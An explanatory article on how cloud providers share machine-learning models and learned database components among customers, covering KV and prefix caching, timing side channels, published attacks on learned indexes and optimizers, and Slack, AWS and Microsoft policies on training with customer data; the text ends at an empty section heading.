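# How clouds share machine-learned models between customers, and what keeps those customers apart

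## How one model comes to serve many customers

Multi-tenant machine learning means running one machine-learning service for several customers at once, on shared hardware and often with a shared model. Engineers call these customers tenants, and the service must keep each tenant's data and requests separate from everyone else's. A bank's help desk, a hospital's note-taking software and a student's homework tool may all send text to the same model on the same machines within the same second, and each customer expects its text to stay hidden from the other two.

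A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, and inference runs the finished model on new input. A shared model is one set of weights that serves more than one tenant, or that a company trained on more than one tenant's data. Inference does not change the weights, so in principle any number of customers can use the same copy. Their requests do leave traces in the surrounding queues, caches, routing records and logs.

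### What a separate copy would cost

The most obvious reason to share a model between customers is the memory it takes up. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, by Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov, gives figures from Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts models. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has over a trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 560 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for this work, has about 80 gigabytes of memory. Seven H100s would hold the weights with no memory left for computation, so each copy of the model needs at least eight. With eight, Cloudflare's own software leaves a little over 30 gigabytes for customers' requests.

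If a hundred tenants each have their own copy of the model, the provider must hold 100 × 560 = 56,000 gigabytes of identical numbers on 800 GPUs. A single shared copy takes 560 gigabytes on eight GPUs. *Securing the Agent* (2026), which describes a design for business software that looks up documents and calls tools, gives the general formula. N tenants using M models need N × M deployments if each tenant has its own, and M if they share.

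The hundredfold saving is a best case that holds if the tenants are mostly idle. Eight GPUs can answer only a limited number of requests, so a provider with a hundred busy tenants has to add copies of the model anyway. But idle tenants are common. *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* (Robinson, Saupe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five customers who each use 10% of a dedicated GPU and could all share one, leaving half of it free.

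Newer models also favor sharing one copy among many customers. DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion parameters for its V4 Pro model, which uses only 49 billion of them to process any one token (a word or piece of a word). The rest must stay in memory because the model may use them for the next token.

### Three ways to divide a model among tenants

Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions*, a guide for companies that build such services, distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, tenant-specific models, each model is trained on one customer's data and serves only that customer. Microsoft recommends this where the data is sensitive, or where one customer's data is of little use in modeling another's. Training costs and storage grow with every new customer.

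With a shared model, all tenants run inference on the same weights. If the provider obtained the model ready-made, no tenant's data went into it. But a provider may instead train the model on data from all its tenants, and the weights then carry some information from each tenant to the others. In that case, Microsoft says tenants should understand and agree to the use of their data. The provider should also remove identifying information and decide beforehand what to do about a tenant who objects, which may mean leaving that tenant's data out. Microsoft also advises treating a model as about as sensitive as the data it was trained on. Pooling can make the model worse if the tenants' data differ enough.

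Tuned shared models lie in between. The provider takes a pretrained base model and tunes it further for each tenant on that tenant's own data. Done naively, this brings back the full copy per customer. The usual escape is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that customises the base for one tenant. In the commonest method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the base weights W stay frozen and training produces two thin matrices, A and B. As Robinson and colleagues write it, an input x then gives the output

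y = xW + xAB

If W has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, it holds about 45 million numbers. With a rank of 32 (the width of A and the height of B), the adapter holds 32 × (4,096 + 11,008), or about 483,000, roughly 1% as many. A hundred adapters would hold more numbers than W, so the serving software swaps them in and out as requests arrive.

*Multi-model endpoints*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a feature of its machine-learning platform, SageMaker, that loads many models on demand into one serving container, a packaged environment with its own software and memory. Unlike in the shared arrangement, the container belongs to a single AWS customer, and only that customer's models can run there, according to AWS's *Multi-Model Endpoint Security*. Microsoft offers a comparable dedicated option, placing a model's weights on virtual machines (software-defined computers) reserved for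 the purpose.

AWS customers don't share a container with one another, but a single customer's own customers may. A software firm that serves its tenants from one container is responsible for matching their requests to the right models. By default, a caller with permission to use the endpoint can invoke any model stored under its address. In *Implementing SaaS Tenant Isolation Using Amazon SageMaker Endpoints and IAM*, Pelts and Fox compare three designs for such a firm. A "silo" gives each tenant a separate stack, so costs rise with every tenant. A "pool" puts everyone's models behind one endpoint, which is cheap, but rarely used models are slow to start. A "bridge" gives tenants a shared entry point but separate endpoints.

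In the pool, a small program tags each request with the tenant's identifier, and an access rule compares the tag with the name of the model file, so Tenant2 can load only tenant2.tar.gz. The identifier stays with the request all the way to the model because the service needs it to choose the right file. When every tenant wants the same model, the service no longer needs the identifier for this, and requests tend to reach the model without it.

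### The path of one request

For example, a travel agency might rent a shared language model. Its software sends the model a prompt of 2,000 tokens, mostly standing instructions ("You are an assistant for ...") followed by a traveller's question.

The prompt arrives at a gateway, the web server at the edge of the service, along with a secret key. The gateway authenticates the request by looking up which account owns the key. At this step the service has the tenant's full identity, but only at the level of the account. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) points to relays, resellers and applications that send many people's requests under one account. The provider therefore treats all the agency's travellers as one tenant, since their requests share the agency's account.

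Authentication has to happen at this outer edge because the inference engine behind it does little authentication itself. The engine runs the model and schedules requests to it; two widely used ones are vLLM and SGLang. According to vLLM's *Security* documentation, the engine's built-in key check covers only some of its web addresses, and at least one uncovered address offers the same inference without a key. The project recommends putting another server in front that accepts requests only to chosen addresses and adds its own authentication.

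The gateway or a load balancer then picks one of several running copies of the model. This choice may ignore which tenant sent the request. For example, Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the engine's code as of August 2025, which scored each copy as four times its number of waiting requests plus its number of running ones, and sent the request to the copy with the lowest score. Cloudflare also lets a client label its session so that follow-up requests return to the region that stores its earlier computation. Chen and colleagues report that after the company's heaviest internal users adopted the label, the share of input tokens that came from stored computation rose from 60% to 80% at peak times.

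Gateways also record failures, and temporarily stop sending requests to a failing copy. If all customers share those records, one customer's errors can change where another's requests go. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) proposes grouping the records by each customer's key name or user ID. Requests with neither would all share one default group.

The gateway then passes the prompt to the engine, usually without the tenant's identity. The engine turns the text into tokens, assigns a request ID, and queues the request with its arrival time, priority and settings. This basic record need not name the customer. Addagada (2026) states in *Governing the KV Cache* that the serving layer does not hold the authenticated principal, the security term for whoever has proved their identity.

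The engine first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, and then generates the reply one token at a time, a phase called decode. In both phases, the model computes a set of vectors for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens to determine which earlier text is relevant. The engine stores these vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Chen and colleagues report that 56 gigabytes can hold the cache for about 1.2 million tokens with the model Llama 4 Scout, or about 50 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the cache for the agency's prompt, which is perhaps eight kilobytes of plain text, takes up about 100 megabytes.

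vLLM divides this memory into blocks of sixteen tokens by default, so the prompt fills 125 of them. The blocks can lie anywhere in the GPU's memory, and a table for each request records where. *BlockJack* (2026) sets out the mechanism: the engine uses the block number in the table both to read and to write. A wrong number would send the agency's request into somebody else's block, and nothing in the lookup itself asks whose block it is.

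Before prefill, the engine checks whether it has seen the beginning of the prompt before. If it has, it reuses the stored keys and values and computes only the remainder. This is prefix caching. To find a match, the engine computes for each full block a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and chains the fingerprints together:

h₀ = H(first 16 tokens), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next 16 tokens)

Because each hash includes the one before it, a match on block 50 means that all earlier blocks match too. By default, the hash does not include the tenant's identity. If a rival agency has bought the same off-the-shelf instructions, its requests reuse the first agency's blocks. Gordic notes that the engine can include other values in the hash, such as the adapter's ID or a "salt", an extra value that separates otherwise identical text. Tenants with their own adapters therefore get separate entries, largely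 as a side effect. vLLM includes a salt only if the request supplies one.

Reusing a stored prefix shortens the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, with a 2,119-token prefix, Addagada measured a TTFT of 149.6 milliseconds without a stored prefix and 32.8 milliseconds with one. That difference is large enough for a customer to detect from outside the system, and researchers have used it to test what other customers have sent.

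Stored blocks also stay in memory after a reply ends. The engine returns them to a pool of free memory, but it erases a block's fingerprint only when it needs the space for something else. Until then, a later request can reuse the block.

Different tenants' requests come closest together during batching. To decode a single token, the GPU has to read the model's active weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Processing fifty requests in the same step spreads much of that reading over fifty tokens. vLLM therefore joins the waiting requests end to end into what Gordic calls a "super sequence", and requests enter and leave it after every step. Position numbers and attention masks ensure that each token draws only on tokens from its own request. Requests from the agency's traveller and the bank's customer sit side by side in one array, kept apart by correct indexing, with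 no permission check at that point.

Some providers run prefill and decode on different machines, since prefill strains the processor and decode strains the memory. The KV cache then has to cross a network. vLLM's connections between machines are insecure by default, and its documentation tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network.

Decode continues until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. The engine sends out tokens labeled with the request ID, and the web server returns them over that request's open connection. The reply reaches the right tenant because every step, from the gateway through the block table and the batch and back, kept track of which request the data belonged to.

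*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of the security of tools that connect to language models, recommends that every request carry a token naming its tenant and that every internal component, including the cache, check the token before serving data. Ordinary cloud storage works this way. A model service that did the same could not reuse one tenant's prefill for another, even if their instructions were identical.

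### Who has to trust whom

A trust boundary is a line between parties or components that data or commands should cross only after a check. A shared service involves four trust relationships, and the risks in each are to confidentiality (nobody reads what they shouldn't), integrity (nobody tampers with data or results) and availability (the service keeps working).

Tenants have to trust one another, even if they don't know it. In Addagada's attacker model, the attacker is an ordinary paying customer who can send any requests they like and time their own replies to the millisecond, but cannot read the GPU's memory or pose as another account. The confidentiality of prompts and replies is at risk, and so is integrity if a fault sends one tenant's lookup into another's blocks. Availability can suffer even without malice. Microsoft warns of "noisy neighbors", large tenants whose training jobs use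 up the machines and leave too little capacity for small ones.

A tenant has to trust the provider, because the provider runs everything. A dishonest provider, or an intruder with its privileges, could read prompts, keep them, train on them, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or cut the customer off. The tenant relies on a contract to prevent most of this. For the models it sells through its Foundry service, Microsoft promises that prompts and replies are not available to other customers or to the companies that made the models, that they are not used to train foundation models without permission, and that a customer's tuned model is available only to that customer. These commitments are clear, but a tenant can't observe whether the provider keeps them. Trusted execution environments are areas of hardware meant to shut out even the machine's operator, so that tenants depend less on the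 provider's promises.

Providers also have reason to distrust the models that customers supply. Models "are just software", as Microsoft puts it, and have no special power to break out of a virtual machine. But software can be hostile, and a customer's upload may include code as well as weights. Some file formats can run code when a program opens them. The vLLM project warns that files in its own cache directories carry this risk, and advises against letting untrusted clients load adapters while the engine is running. An attacker whose code runs on the platform threatens the provider's credentials and, if the isolation between machines fails, every neighbouring customer's data, results and service.

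Finally, a company that owns a model may have someone else host it. The host, or a thief inside it, could copy the weights, alter them, or stop serving them, and those weights may be the owner's most valuable property. Amazon's Bedrock service, which rents out models from many companies, copies each model into accounts that only AWS operates. AWS's *Data protection* stresses that this benefits tenants, because model makers can't access those accounts and so can't see customers' prompts. It also means that the models' owners can't see how AWS treats their weights.

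That separation now has exceptions. Under AWS's *Data retention* rules, customers who want to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 must first opt in to sharing their prompts and the models' replies with Anthropic, which may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. These customers therefore have to trust Anthropic as well as AWS. AWS considers exemptions case by case, and most models on Bedrock have no such requirement.

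### Leaks without a break-in

An attacker can sometimes avoid having to get past a check by using a side channel, an observable by-product of a computation, such as how long it took, that reveals information the output does not. The standard example is the processor cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that keeps copies of recently used data. Reading from main memory instead can take tens or hundreds of times longer, and any program can time its own reads.

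Suppose two customers' programs run on the same processor, and one of them, while encrypting, reads one table entry when a bit of its secret key is 1 and a different entry when the bit is 0. In an attack called Prime+Probe, the other program fills the matching parts of the cache with its own data, waits, and then times how long it takes to read that data back. If one part is slow to read, the victim must have pushed the attacker's data out of it by using the matching table entry. This reveals a bit of the key without the attacker reading the victim's memory. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024) explains that Prime+Probe is especially dangerous when aimed at the last-level cache, because the attacker and victim don't need to share a processor core or any memory pages. The attacker must first get a program running on the victim's physical machine,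 and then find which parts of the cache to watch.

A prefix cache in an inference engine may also leak information through timing. In Prime+Probe, the attacker learns from a slow read which cache location the victim touched. With a prefix cache, the signal is a fast response, which suggests that a prompt with the same opening text is already cached.

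## Databases that learn from all their users

A database whose models adapt to its users can leak information through timing, much as a prefix cache can. These models are easy to overlook because users never see their predictions. Someone who looks up an order gets the right order whatever the model predicted, and a poor prediction only makes the lookup slower.

Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learned Systems Security*, studied what those differences in speed reveal. A journal published a revised version, *Learned-Database Systems Security*, in 2025. The researchers call a system "learned" if it uses machine learning internally to improve its performance, and they trace the weaknesses of such systems to two causes.

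A database that learns from all its users can add a flow of information between them. Database permissions might let a clerk read the orders table but not the salaries table. But all users typically share one index, which locates records, and one query optimizer, which chooses how to compute an answer. If the database trains either of these on everyone's data or queries, the payroll department's activity can change how long the clerk's queries take, and permissions don't block this flow of information.

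The other cause is weak worst-case behavior. Designers usually build a learned component to be fast on typical inputs, and may give up the limits on time and memory that older methods guarantee. An attacker can then search for an unusual input that makes the component exceed those limits.

Schuster and colleagues surveyed eight kinds of shared component, including optimizers, indexes and job schedulers. They concluded that learning exposes all eight to timing attacks and to poisoning, in which an attacker feeds a model data chosen to make it perform badly. For example, if a forecasting model predicts heavy use of one column, the database might build a temporary index for it. A user who notices that queries on this column have sped up can infer that other people are working with it. Most of the survey is reasoning of this kind, but the researchers also attacked three real systems.

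### Finding out whether somebody ran a query

A database can usually compute an answer in several ways. To match customers with their orders, it can go through one table and look up the matching rows in the other, or sort both tables and merge them. The better plan depends on the sizes of the tables and on how many rows pass each filter, which the optimizer has to estimate before the query runs.

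BAO is a research system that adds machine learning to PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. Schuster and colleagues say Microsoft uses it in production. For each query, PostgreSQL generates a plan under each of several settings, such as with merging allowed or forbidden, and BAO's model picks one. After every N queries, BAO retrains the model on those N queries.

In a first experiment, the researchers timed each of 40 benchmark queries twice, once when BAO had trained on it and once when it hadn't. Many queries ran much faster when BAO had trained on them, and for complex queries the difference was often several seconds. The difference almost disappeared with BAO switched off, so PostgreSQL's ordinary caching can't explain it.

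An attacker can use the gap for membership inference, which is working out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. BAO trains on the last batch of N queries, so membership means that somebody ran the query recently. If the query totals severance pay for one office, this could suggest that layoffs are planned there.

The attacker first times the query under each plan, then trains a private copy of BAO many times, with and without the query in the batch, and counts how often the copy picks each plan. Suppose the query takes 4 seconds under plan A and 11 seconds under plan B. In 50 trainings that include the query, the copy picks plan A 12 times. In 50 trainings without it, the copy picks plan A once. The attacker now runs the query on the real database and gets an answer after 4 seconds, so the database must have used plan A. Of the 13 trainings that led to plan A, 12 included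 the query:

12 / (12 + 1) ≈ 92%

This percentage is the test's precision, the share of its positive results that are correct. The test's recall, the share of true cases it detects, is only 24%, because plan A appeared in 12 of the 50 trainings that included the query.

Those invented numbers are close to the better results in the second experiment. Schuster and colleagues simulated the attack on 167 complex queries with batches of 100, repeating the training 50 times for each query. For a quarter of the queries, one of the plans indicated a recent run with a precision above 90%, and the average recall for these queries was 24%. For another 22%, the best precision was 60% or less, little better than a coin toss. For more queries, 47%, the attack could show with a precision above 90% that nobody had run the query, though the average recall was only 15%.

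The precision figures depend on the experiment's even split between batches with and without the query. If the attacker in the example had put the chance of a recent run at 1% beforehand, the 4-second answer would raise it to about 11%. The attacker also needs to know the database's contents to train a realistic copy. A curious colleague with broad reading rights might know them, but a rival tenant whose data the database keeps separate probably wouldn't. And the attacker's own test query joins the next training batch, so a later test may detect the earlier one.

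### Making an index run out of memory

An index tells a database where to find the record for a given key, such as a customer number. The traditional choice is a B-tree, a balanced tree of sorted keys whose depth grows only with the logarithm of their number. A learned index predicts the position instead. If n keys are in sorted order and F(k) is the fraction of them that are no larger than k, then

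position of k ≈ n × F(k)

ALEX, a learned index from 2020, approximates this curve with a tree of straight lines. To find a key, it computes a position from one of the lines and searches outward from there if the key is somewhere else.

ALEX leaves gaps in its arrays for new keys. It also gives a parent node several pointers to the same child. When the child becomes too full, ALEX can then split it in two and divide the pointers between the halves. If only one pointer leads to the child, ALEX first doubles the parent's array of pointers.

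An attacker can force this doubling repeatedly by choosing a spot and inserting ever smaller keys beside it. Every new key lands in the leftmost child, which keeps splitting, while the spare pointers to its right go unused. After s doublings, the array is 2ˢ times its original length. ALEX never redistributes the pointers because its designers judged that retraining parent nodes would add too much overhead in ordinary use.

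By default, ALEX's pointer array stops growing at 16 megabytes, so the attacker in Schuster and colleagues' experiment moved to a new random spot after every 10,000 keys. At eight bytes each, those keys take up 80 kilobytes, and ALEX may allocate 200 times as much memory for pointers in response.

The researchers loaded ALEX with 10 million keys and attacked it on two machines. On the one with 16 gigabytes of memory, ALEX crashed within 14 seconds, after 14 million insertions. On the one with 512 gigabytes, it crashed after 12 minutes with one dataset and 15 with another (the paper's introduction gives about ten). The 12-minute crash took 280 million insertions, enough to attack 28,000 spots. With a 16-megabyte pointer array for each spot, the arrays would fill about 450 gigabytes. With ordinary insertions, ALEX used little more than 10 gigabytes throughout.

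The attacker needs only permission to insert keys and a rough idea of their range. An operator could look for users whose insertions cause too many splits, but an index normally has no information about which user sent a key, just as an inference engine often has none about which tenant sent a prompt. Even with that information, the operator would have trouble detecting an attacker who works slowly or uses several accounts.

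Later work has mostly studied attacks that slow lookups. Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, tested ALEX with up to 200,000 hostile keys. Planting them before ALEX built the index slowed lookups by at most 3%, but inserting them in batches afterwards made lookups up to 2.8 times slower. Keys drawn at random often ended up doing as much damage as keys aimed at ALEX's largest node, so the attack takes little skill. However, ordinary growth might cause a similar slowdown, and Jue did not run the batch insertions on a B-tree for comparison.

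### An index that reflects other people's keys

The natural remedy for ALEX's problem is an index with firm limits, such as PGM, another learned index from 2020. PGM also approximates the positions of keys with straight lines, but it adds lines until no prediction is off by more than a fixed number of places, ε. A second level of lines approximates the first, and so on up to a single starting point. A lookup searches a window of about 2ε places at each level, which limits how slow it can get. The time per insertion, averaged over many insertions, also has a guaranteed limit.

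However, some key distributions take more lines to approximate than others. More lines can mean more levels, which slow down lookups for everyone, including users who are allowed to see only their own records.

Schuster and colleagues built indexes over two sets of keys of equal size. In one, the keys followed a single bell curve, and in the other they formed 50 narrow clusters. The researchers added 100 keys belonging to an attacker, who timed lookups of those keys alone. They ran the test on PGM with various values of ε and on a B-tree, and then repeated it while rebuilding the index between lookups to suppress the effects of the processor's cache. The average lookup times, in nanoseconds, include these:

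| Index | One curve | 50 clusters | One curve, rebuilt | 50 clusters, rebuilt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PGM, ε = 16 | 126 | 120 | 207 | 183 |
| PGM, ε = 64 | 143 | 118 | 240 | 194 |
| PGM, ε = 1,024 | 191 | 142 | 330 | 276 |
| B-tree | 112 | 99 | 185 | 186 |

Without rebuilding, even the B-tree showed a difference of 13 nanoseconds, more than PGM did with ε = 16. Rebuilding removed the B-tree's difference but not PGM's, which supports the paper's claim that PGM's leak comes from the algorithm itself. The number of levels can't fully explain the leak, because with ε = 16 PGM had three levels for both sets of keys and the times still differed.

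This result is much weaker than recovering someone's keys. The attacker distinguished two distributions that the researchers had picked in advance, using averages over 50 repetitions on a single machine. Over a network, where delays vary by far more than 50 nanoseconds, the attacker would need many more measurements. Still, the experiment shows that an upper limit on lookup time doesn't stop other users' data from affecting a lookup's speed.

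PGM's limits don't prevent poisoning either. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (2026) describes an attack that plants keys before PGM builds the index, and reports that it consistently degrades performance more than earlier insertion attacks on ALEX. Jue, by contrast, found that planted keys barely affect ALEX, so a defense that works for one learned index may not work for another.

### Amazon Redshift's local and global models

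Commercial databases now use learned components too. *Learned Query Optimizer in Alibaba MaxCompute* (2026) describes LOAM, a learned query optimizer that Alibaba built for its multi-tenant data warehouse. Amazon's papers on its data warehouse, Redshift, give more detail about what the company learns and from which customers.

Redshift predicts how long each query will take and sends short and long queries to different queues, so that a quick report doesn't wait behind an hour-long calculation. According to *Auto-WLM* (Saxena et al., 2023), Redshift already used such predictions to schedule every query by 2023. Each customer's cluster (its own group of machines) had a separate model trained on that cluster's queries, so a new customer started with no training data.

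Wu, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Stage*, proposed a successor with three stages. The first is a cache of the running times of recent queries on the same cluster. It covers about 60% of queries, since many customers refresh the same dashboards all day. If a query is in the cache, Stage predicts

0.8 × (average of earlier times) + 0.2 × (latest time)

For a query that isn't in the cache, Stage predicts the run time with a local model trained on that customer's cluster. The local model consists of ten small models, and Stage treats disagreement among their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. If the prediction is uncertain and the predicted run time is long, Stage uses a global model, a neural network trained on queries from many customers. In tests, Stage used the global model for about 3% of queries.

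For the global model, the team collected logs of query plans from customers' clusters. For each step in a plan, the model receives the type of operation, its estimated cost, the estimated number of rows produced, the width of the rows, the storage format and the size of the table. It also receives the cluster's hardware and the number of queries running at the time. The listed inputs don't include the text of queries or the contents of tables, but a table's row count can itself be a business secret, for example if each row represents a customer.

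Wu and colleagues do not discuss privacy. They don't mention whether customers consented to the use of their logs, and they report no test of whether the global model reveals anything about those customers. An attacker would have little to work with, since the model outputs only an estimated time, which affects a user mainly through the choice of queue. BAO shows that limited output can still leak information, but nobody seems to have tried to extract any from this model.

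On the 10.5 million test queries that missed the cache, the global model's average error was 23.8 seconds, against 21.5 for the local models, even though it had trained on far more data. It did better than the local models on the queries for which Stage would use it, with an average error of 135 seconds against 165. The researchers found nearly identical plans from different customers that took drastically different times, and no amount of such data can teach a model to tell them apart. They write that the result "casts serious doubt" on the idea that models trained across customers can beat models fitted to each one. When they published, Amazon had deployed the cache and the local models but was still looking for a more robust global model.

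Each customer therefore has its own predictor, but a large company may have hundreds of people on one cluster, all sharing the cache and the local model. Once one employee has run a query, the cache changes its predicted time and perhaps the queue it is placed in, and a colleague who runs the same query might notice the difference. In their survey, Schuster and colleagues list performance predictors among the components open to timing attacks, but they did not attack one.

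### Whether shared learning has to leak

Schuster and colleagues argue that some leakage is inherent whenever several parties share a learned component. If the component uses the history of other people's queries and data to speed up an attacker's query, the query's timing depends on that history, and enough measurements will reveal something about it. Timing would reveal nothing if its probability distribution were the same whatever the history, but then the component couldn't be using that history to speed up the attacker's query.

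The argument doesn't show how much information leaks. "Something about H" could be a single query about severance pay, or only that the database is busy on Mondays. The argument also concerns the time the attacker observes, and a provider may want an efficient plan for other reasons. According to the paper, making every reply take the same time would cancel the benefit of learning. Users would lose that benefit, but a better plan would still save the provider processor time. However, every reply would have to take as long as the slowest one the provider wants to disguise.

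A shared database can leak data even without a learned component. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) attacks row-level security, an ordinary PostgreSQL feature that hides rows from users who lack permission to see them. The attacker times one query known to match no rows and another known to match one, then finds the midpoint between the two times. If a new query takes longer than that, it has matched a row, even if PostgreSQL doesn't show it. By combining such tests, the attacker can recover entire hidden rows. This leak is more serious than any in the three experiments on learned systems.

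Giving each user a separate model removes the shared history and therefore this particular leak. The paper's claim concerns shared components, so separate models don't contradict it, but they show that a provider can often avoid the problem. Stage's results suggest that separation may reduce accuracy only slightly once a customer has enough data. Small users would be worse off. If BAO retrained separately for each user after every 100 queries, someone who ran five queries a day would wait 20 days for the first update. Some providers promise separation anyway. In *AI Insights*, a brief answer on its website, the database host Aiven rules out using one customer's data to optimize another's database, but it doesn't explain how it ensures this.

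The choice may be easier still for indexes, because the B-tree in the PGM experiment was faster than PGM in almost every comparison and leaked almost nothing after rebuilding. PGM was faster only on the clustered keys after rebuilding, by a few nanoseconds and with the smallest values of ε. PGM also takes up less memory and may perform better on other data, but the operator of a database with mutually distrustful users should check that a learned index is worth having.

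Delaying updates is a weaker defense. BAO already waits for a full batch before it retrains, and the attack still worked. With a batch of 10,000 queries, each query would have less influence and it would be harder to tell how recently one ran, but BAO would adapt more slowly. The simulation used only batches of 100, so it doesn't show how quickly the signal weakens as batches grow.

Adding random delays to replies doesn't help much if the attacker can repeat a query. Averaging n measurements divides the random error by √n. If BAO's plans take 4 and 11 seconds and the database adds noise with a standard deviation of 7 seconds, averaging 49 repetitions reduces the error to 1 second, and the attacker can easily tell the plans apart. The row-level attack takes the fastest of several attempts, which discards most of the added delay.

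Repeating a query can't average away noise added during training, because that noise stays fixed until the model retrains. Differential privacy, which calibrates such noise so that no single record changes the model much, could make it hard to tell whether one query was in BAO's batch. Schuster and colleagues suggest it as a partial remedy but did not test it, and they call its effect on performance an open question. *Differentially Private Learned Indexes* (2024) applies it to encrypted databases to limit what the index itself reveals, so it does not show how differential privacy would affect timing between tenants.

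Standard differential privacy would probably not stop the attack on PGM. It hides individual keys, but the attack detects the overall distribution of the other users' keys, which hardly changes when one key is added or removed. Differential privacy is designed to preserve that distribution, and a learned index needs it to predict where the keys are.

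## Slack and the models trained on customers' messages

Slack, a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, trains some of its models on data from many customers. Each tenant is a workspace, a private area for one customer's channels, direct messages and files. Messages between colleagues are much more sensitive than the row counts and cost estimates used to train Redshift's global model.

### The global models and the opt-out

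In the spring of 2024, Slack told customers in its *Privacy Principles* that its systems analyzed their messages, files and usage information to develop models. Slack called the models that serve all customers "global models" and described four features that used machine learning.

To recommend channels, Slack used external models that had never trained on Slack messages to score how similar two topics were. A global model then learned from those scores and from whether people had joined the channels it recommended before. The search model learned from numbers such as how often people had clicked on a message and how many words the message shared with the query. For emoji suggestions, an external model might classify the mood of a message, and Slack would suggest an emoji that the same workspace often used for that mood.

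A leak would be easiest to see in autocomplete, because its output is text. When someone types the first few letters, Slack offers a phrase such as "Customer Support". The candidate phrases come from public messages in the user's own workspace. An algorithm that has learned from all customers' past choices picks among them, using only similarity scores and counts. If Slack built it that way, a law firm's phrases can't turn up in a bakery's suggestions, because they were never among the bakery's candidates.

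Slack promised not to build global models that could "learn, memorize, or be able to reproduce some part of Customer Data". Customers could also opt out. To do so, a workspace owner had to email Slack's customer service with the workspace's address and a set subject line, then wait for a reply. Slack would then use that workspace's data only to improve the workspace itself, and the workspace would keep all the benefits of the global models.

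So a customer who opted out gave up nothing, and any customer with even a slight worry had a reason to send the email. If every customer had sent it, Slack would have had no data for its global models. The arrangement depended on most customers not knowing they could opt out, or not bothering to.

### What users objected to

The Stack's *Slack is scraping your messages and files to train AI by default* found identical wording in archived copies of the policy from October 2023, months before the row over it. The Stack, itself a Slack customer, did not recall any clear notice of it. The contract terms that Slack (2024) updated in April also had customers instruct Salesforce to process their data "to train models". According to Devlin's (2024) *Slack Updates AI Principles After Customer Data Training Uproar*, the row began in mid-May, when Corey Quinn, an executive at the DuckBill Group, posted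 about the principles on X.

Many users wanted Slack to leave their data out unless they agreed, as ITPro's *Slack refutes claims that customer data is used to train AI models* reported, and they disliked having to send an email to opt out. heise online's *AI training with messages* pointed out that individual users could not opt out. An employee who minded had to persuade whoever ran the company's account to do it.

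Part of the anger came from a misunderstanding. Stanford University IT's *Slack's Data Privacy* (2024) explained that a viral post had wrongly suggested that Slack used customer data to train Slack AI, then a separate paid product. Slack AI used other companies' language models, which Slack hosted itself and did not train on customers' messages. But Slack's own principles confirmed that the complaint about the default was accurate.

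Slack replied on May 17, admitting that it "could have done a better job of explaining our approach", and rewrote the principles the same day. In the new text, Slack ruled out developing generative models with customer data and mentioned analyzing messages only for non-generative models, such as those for emoji and channels. It still analyzed messages and still had customers opt out by email. Salesforce also told HotHardware that the platform's models "do not access original message content" in direct messages (*Users Freak Out As Slack Is Caught Snooping Messages*, 2024). That fits a design in which global models receive only scores, although some program has to read a message to score it.

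### Slack's policy in 2026

The version of Slack's *Privacy Principles* with a 2026 copyright line still describes analyzing messages and files for predictive models, and customers still opt out by email. Some promises are narrower than before. Slack used to rule out global models that could "learn, memorize, or be able to reproduce" customer data, and now rules out only models that could reproduce it. Slack also used to say that its search model learned "without learning from the underlying text", and now says only that the model cannot reproduce a query or a result. The new wording permits more, because a model can learn from text, and even memorize some of it, without anyone knowing how to extract it.

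Slack requires a customer's "affirmative opt-in consent" before training generative models on that customer's data. Slack's *AI Principles* go further and say that customer data is never used to train large language models.

Slack is less clear about what its predictive models train on. It lists the models behind search ranking, recommendations and autocomplete as global in a guide to its data practices, and says of each that "no Customer Data is used for training". But its February contract terms (Slack, 2026) still have customers instruct Salesforce to process their data to train models, and refer them to the opt-out.

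These statements can all be true if Slack doesn't count numbers derived from messages as customer data. For example, a program reads a message and produces a similarity score of 0.83, and the global model trains on that score. Slack also treats clicks and other usage information as separate from customer data. But if no customer data goes into the global models, it is unclear what an opt-out from training them would exclude. The contract gives Salesforce the widest permission, so a cautious customer would go by that.

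### What Amazon and Microsoft do by default

AWS also uses some customers' content unless they opt out. Its May 2026 service terms list about ten services where this applies, including Transcribe, which turns speech into text, and Translate. AWS may store what customers submit to these services, possibly outside the region they chose, and use it to improve the services. It may also use content that isn't personal data to improve its own and its affiliates' other machine-learning technology. Bedrock, AWS's model-rental service, isn't on the list. ConductAtlas' *Customer may opt out of AI Service Content usage*, a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that the opt-out clause was still in the terms on October 2, 2026.

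Personal data is a narrower category than confidential data. The message "We will close the Leeds plant in March" names nobody, but a manufacturer might mind losing control of it much more than losing control of a list of email addresses.

AWS's opt-out is easier to use than Slack's. An administrator sets one policy for the whole organization. According to AWS's *Opt out from all supported Amazon AI services*, this policy also covers services that AWS adds later, and individual accounts can't change it. AWS's *AI services opt-out policies* says that opting out also deletes the copies of customer data that a service has kept to improve itself. On that page, AWS lists model training as one use of those copies but doesn't promise to retrain models that have already learned from them.

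AWS may receive the words of people who aren't its customers. If a call center uses Transcribe, AWS makes the call center responsible for telling callers how AWS uses the recordings and for getting any consent the law requires. Callers, like employees on Slack, depend on someone else to opt out.

Microsoft has the opposite default and says it "does not use customer data to train shared models". For the models it sells through Foundry, it also says that prompts and replies are not used to improve its own or other companies' products without the customer's explicit permission. Microsoft may still store a sample of these prompts and replies for its staff to read when checking for abuse.

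### How a model can repeat one customer's text

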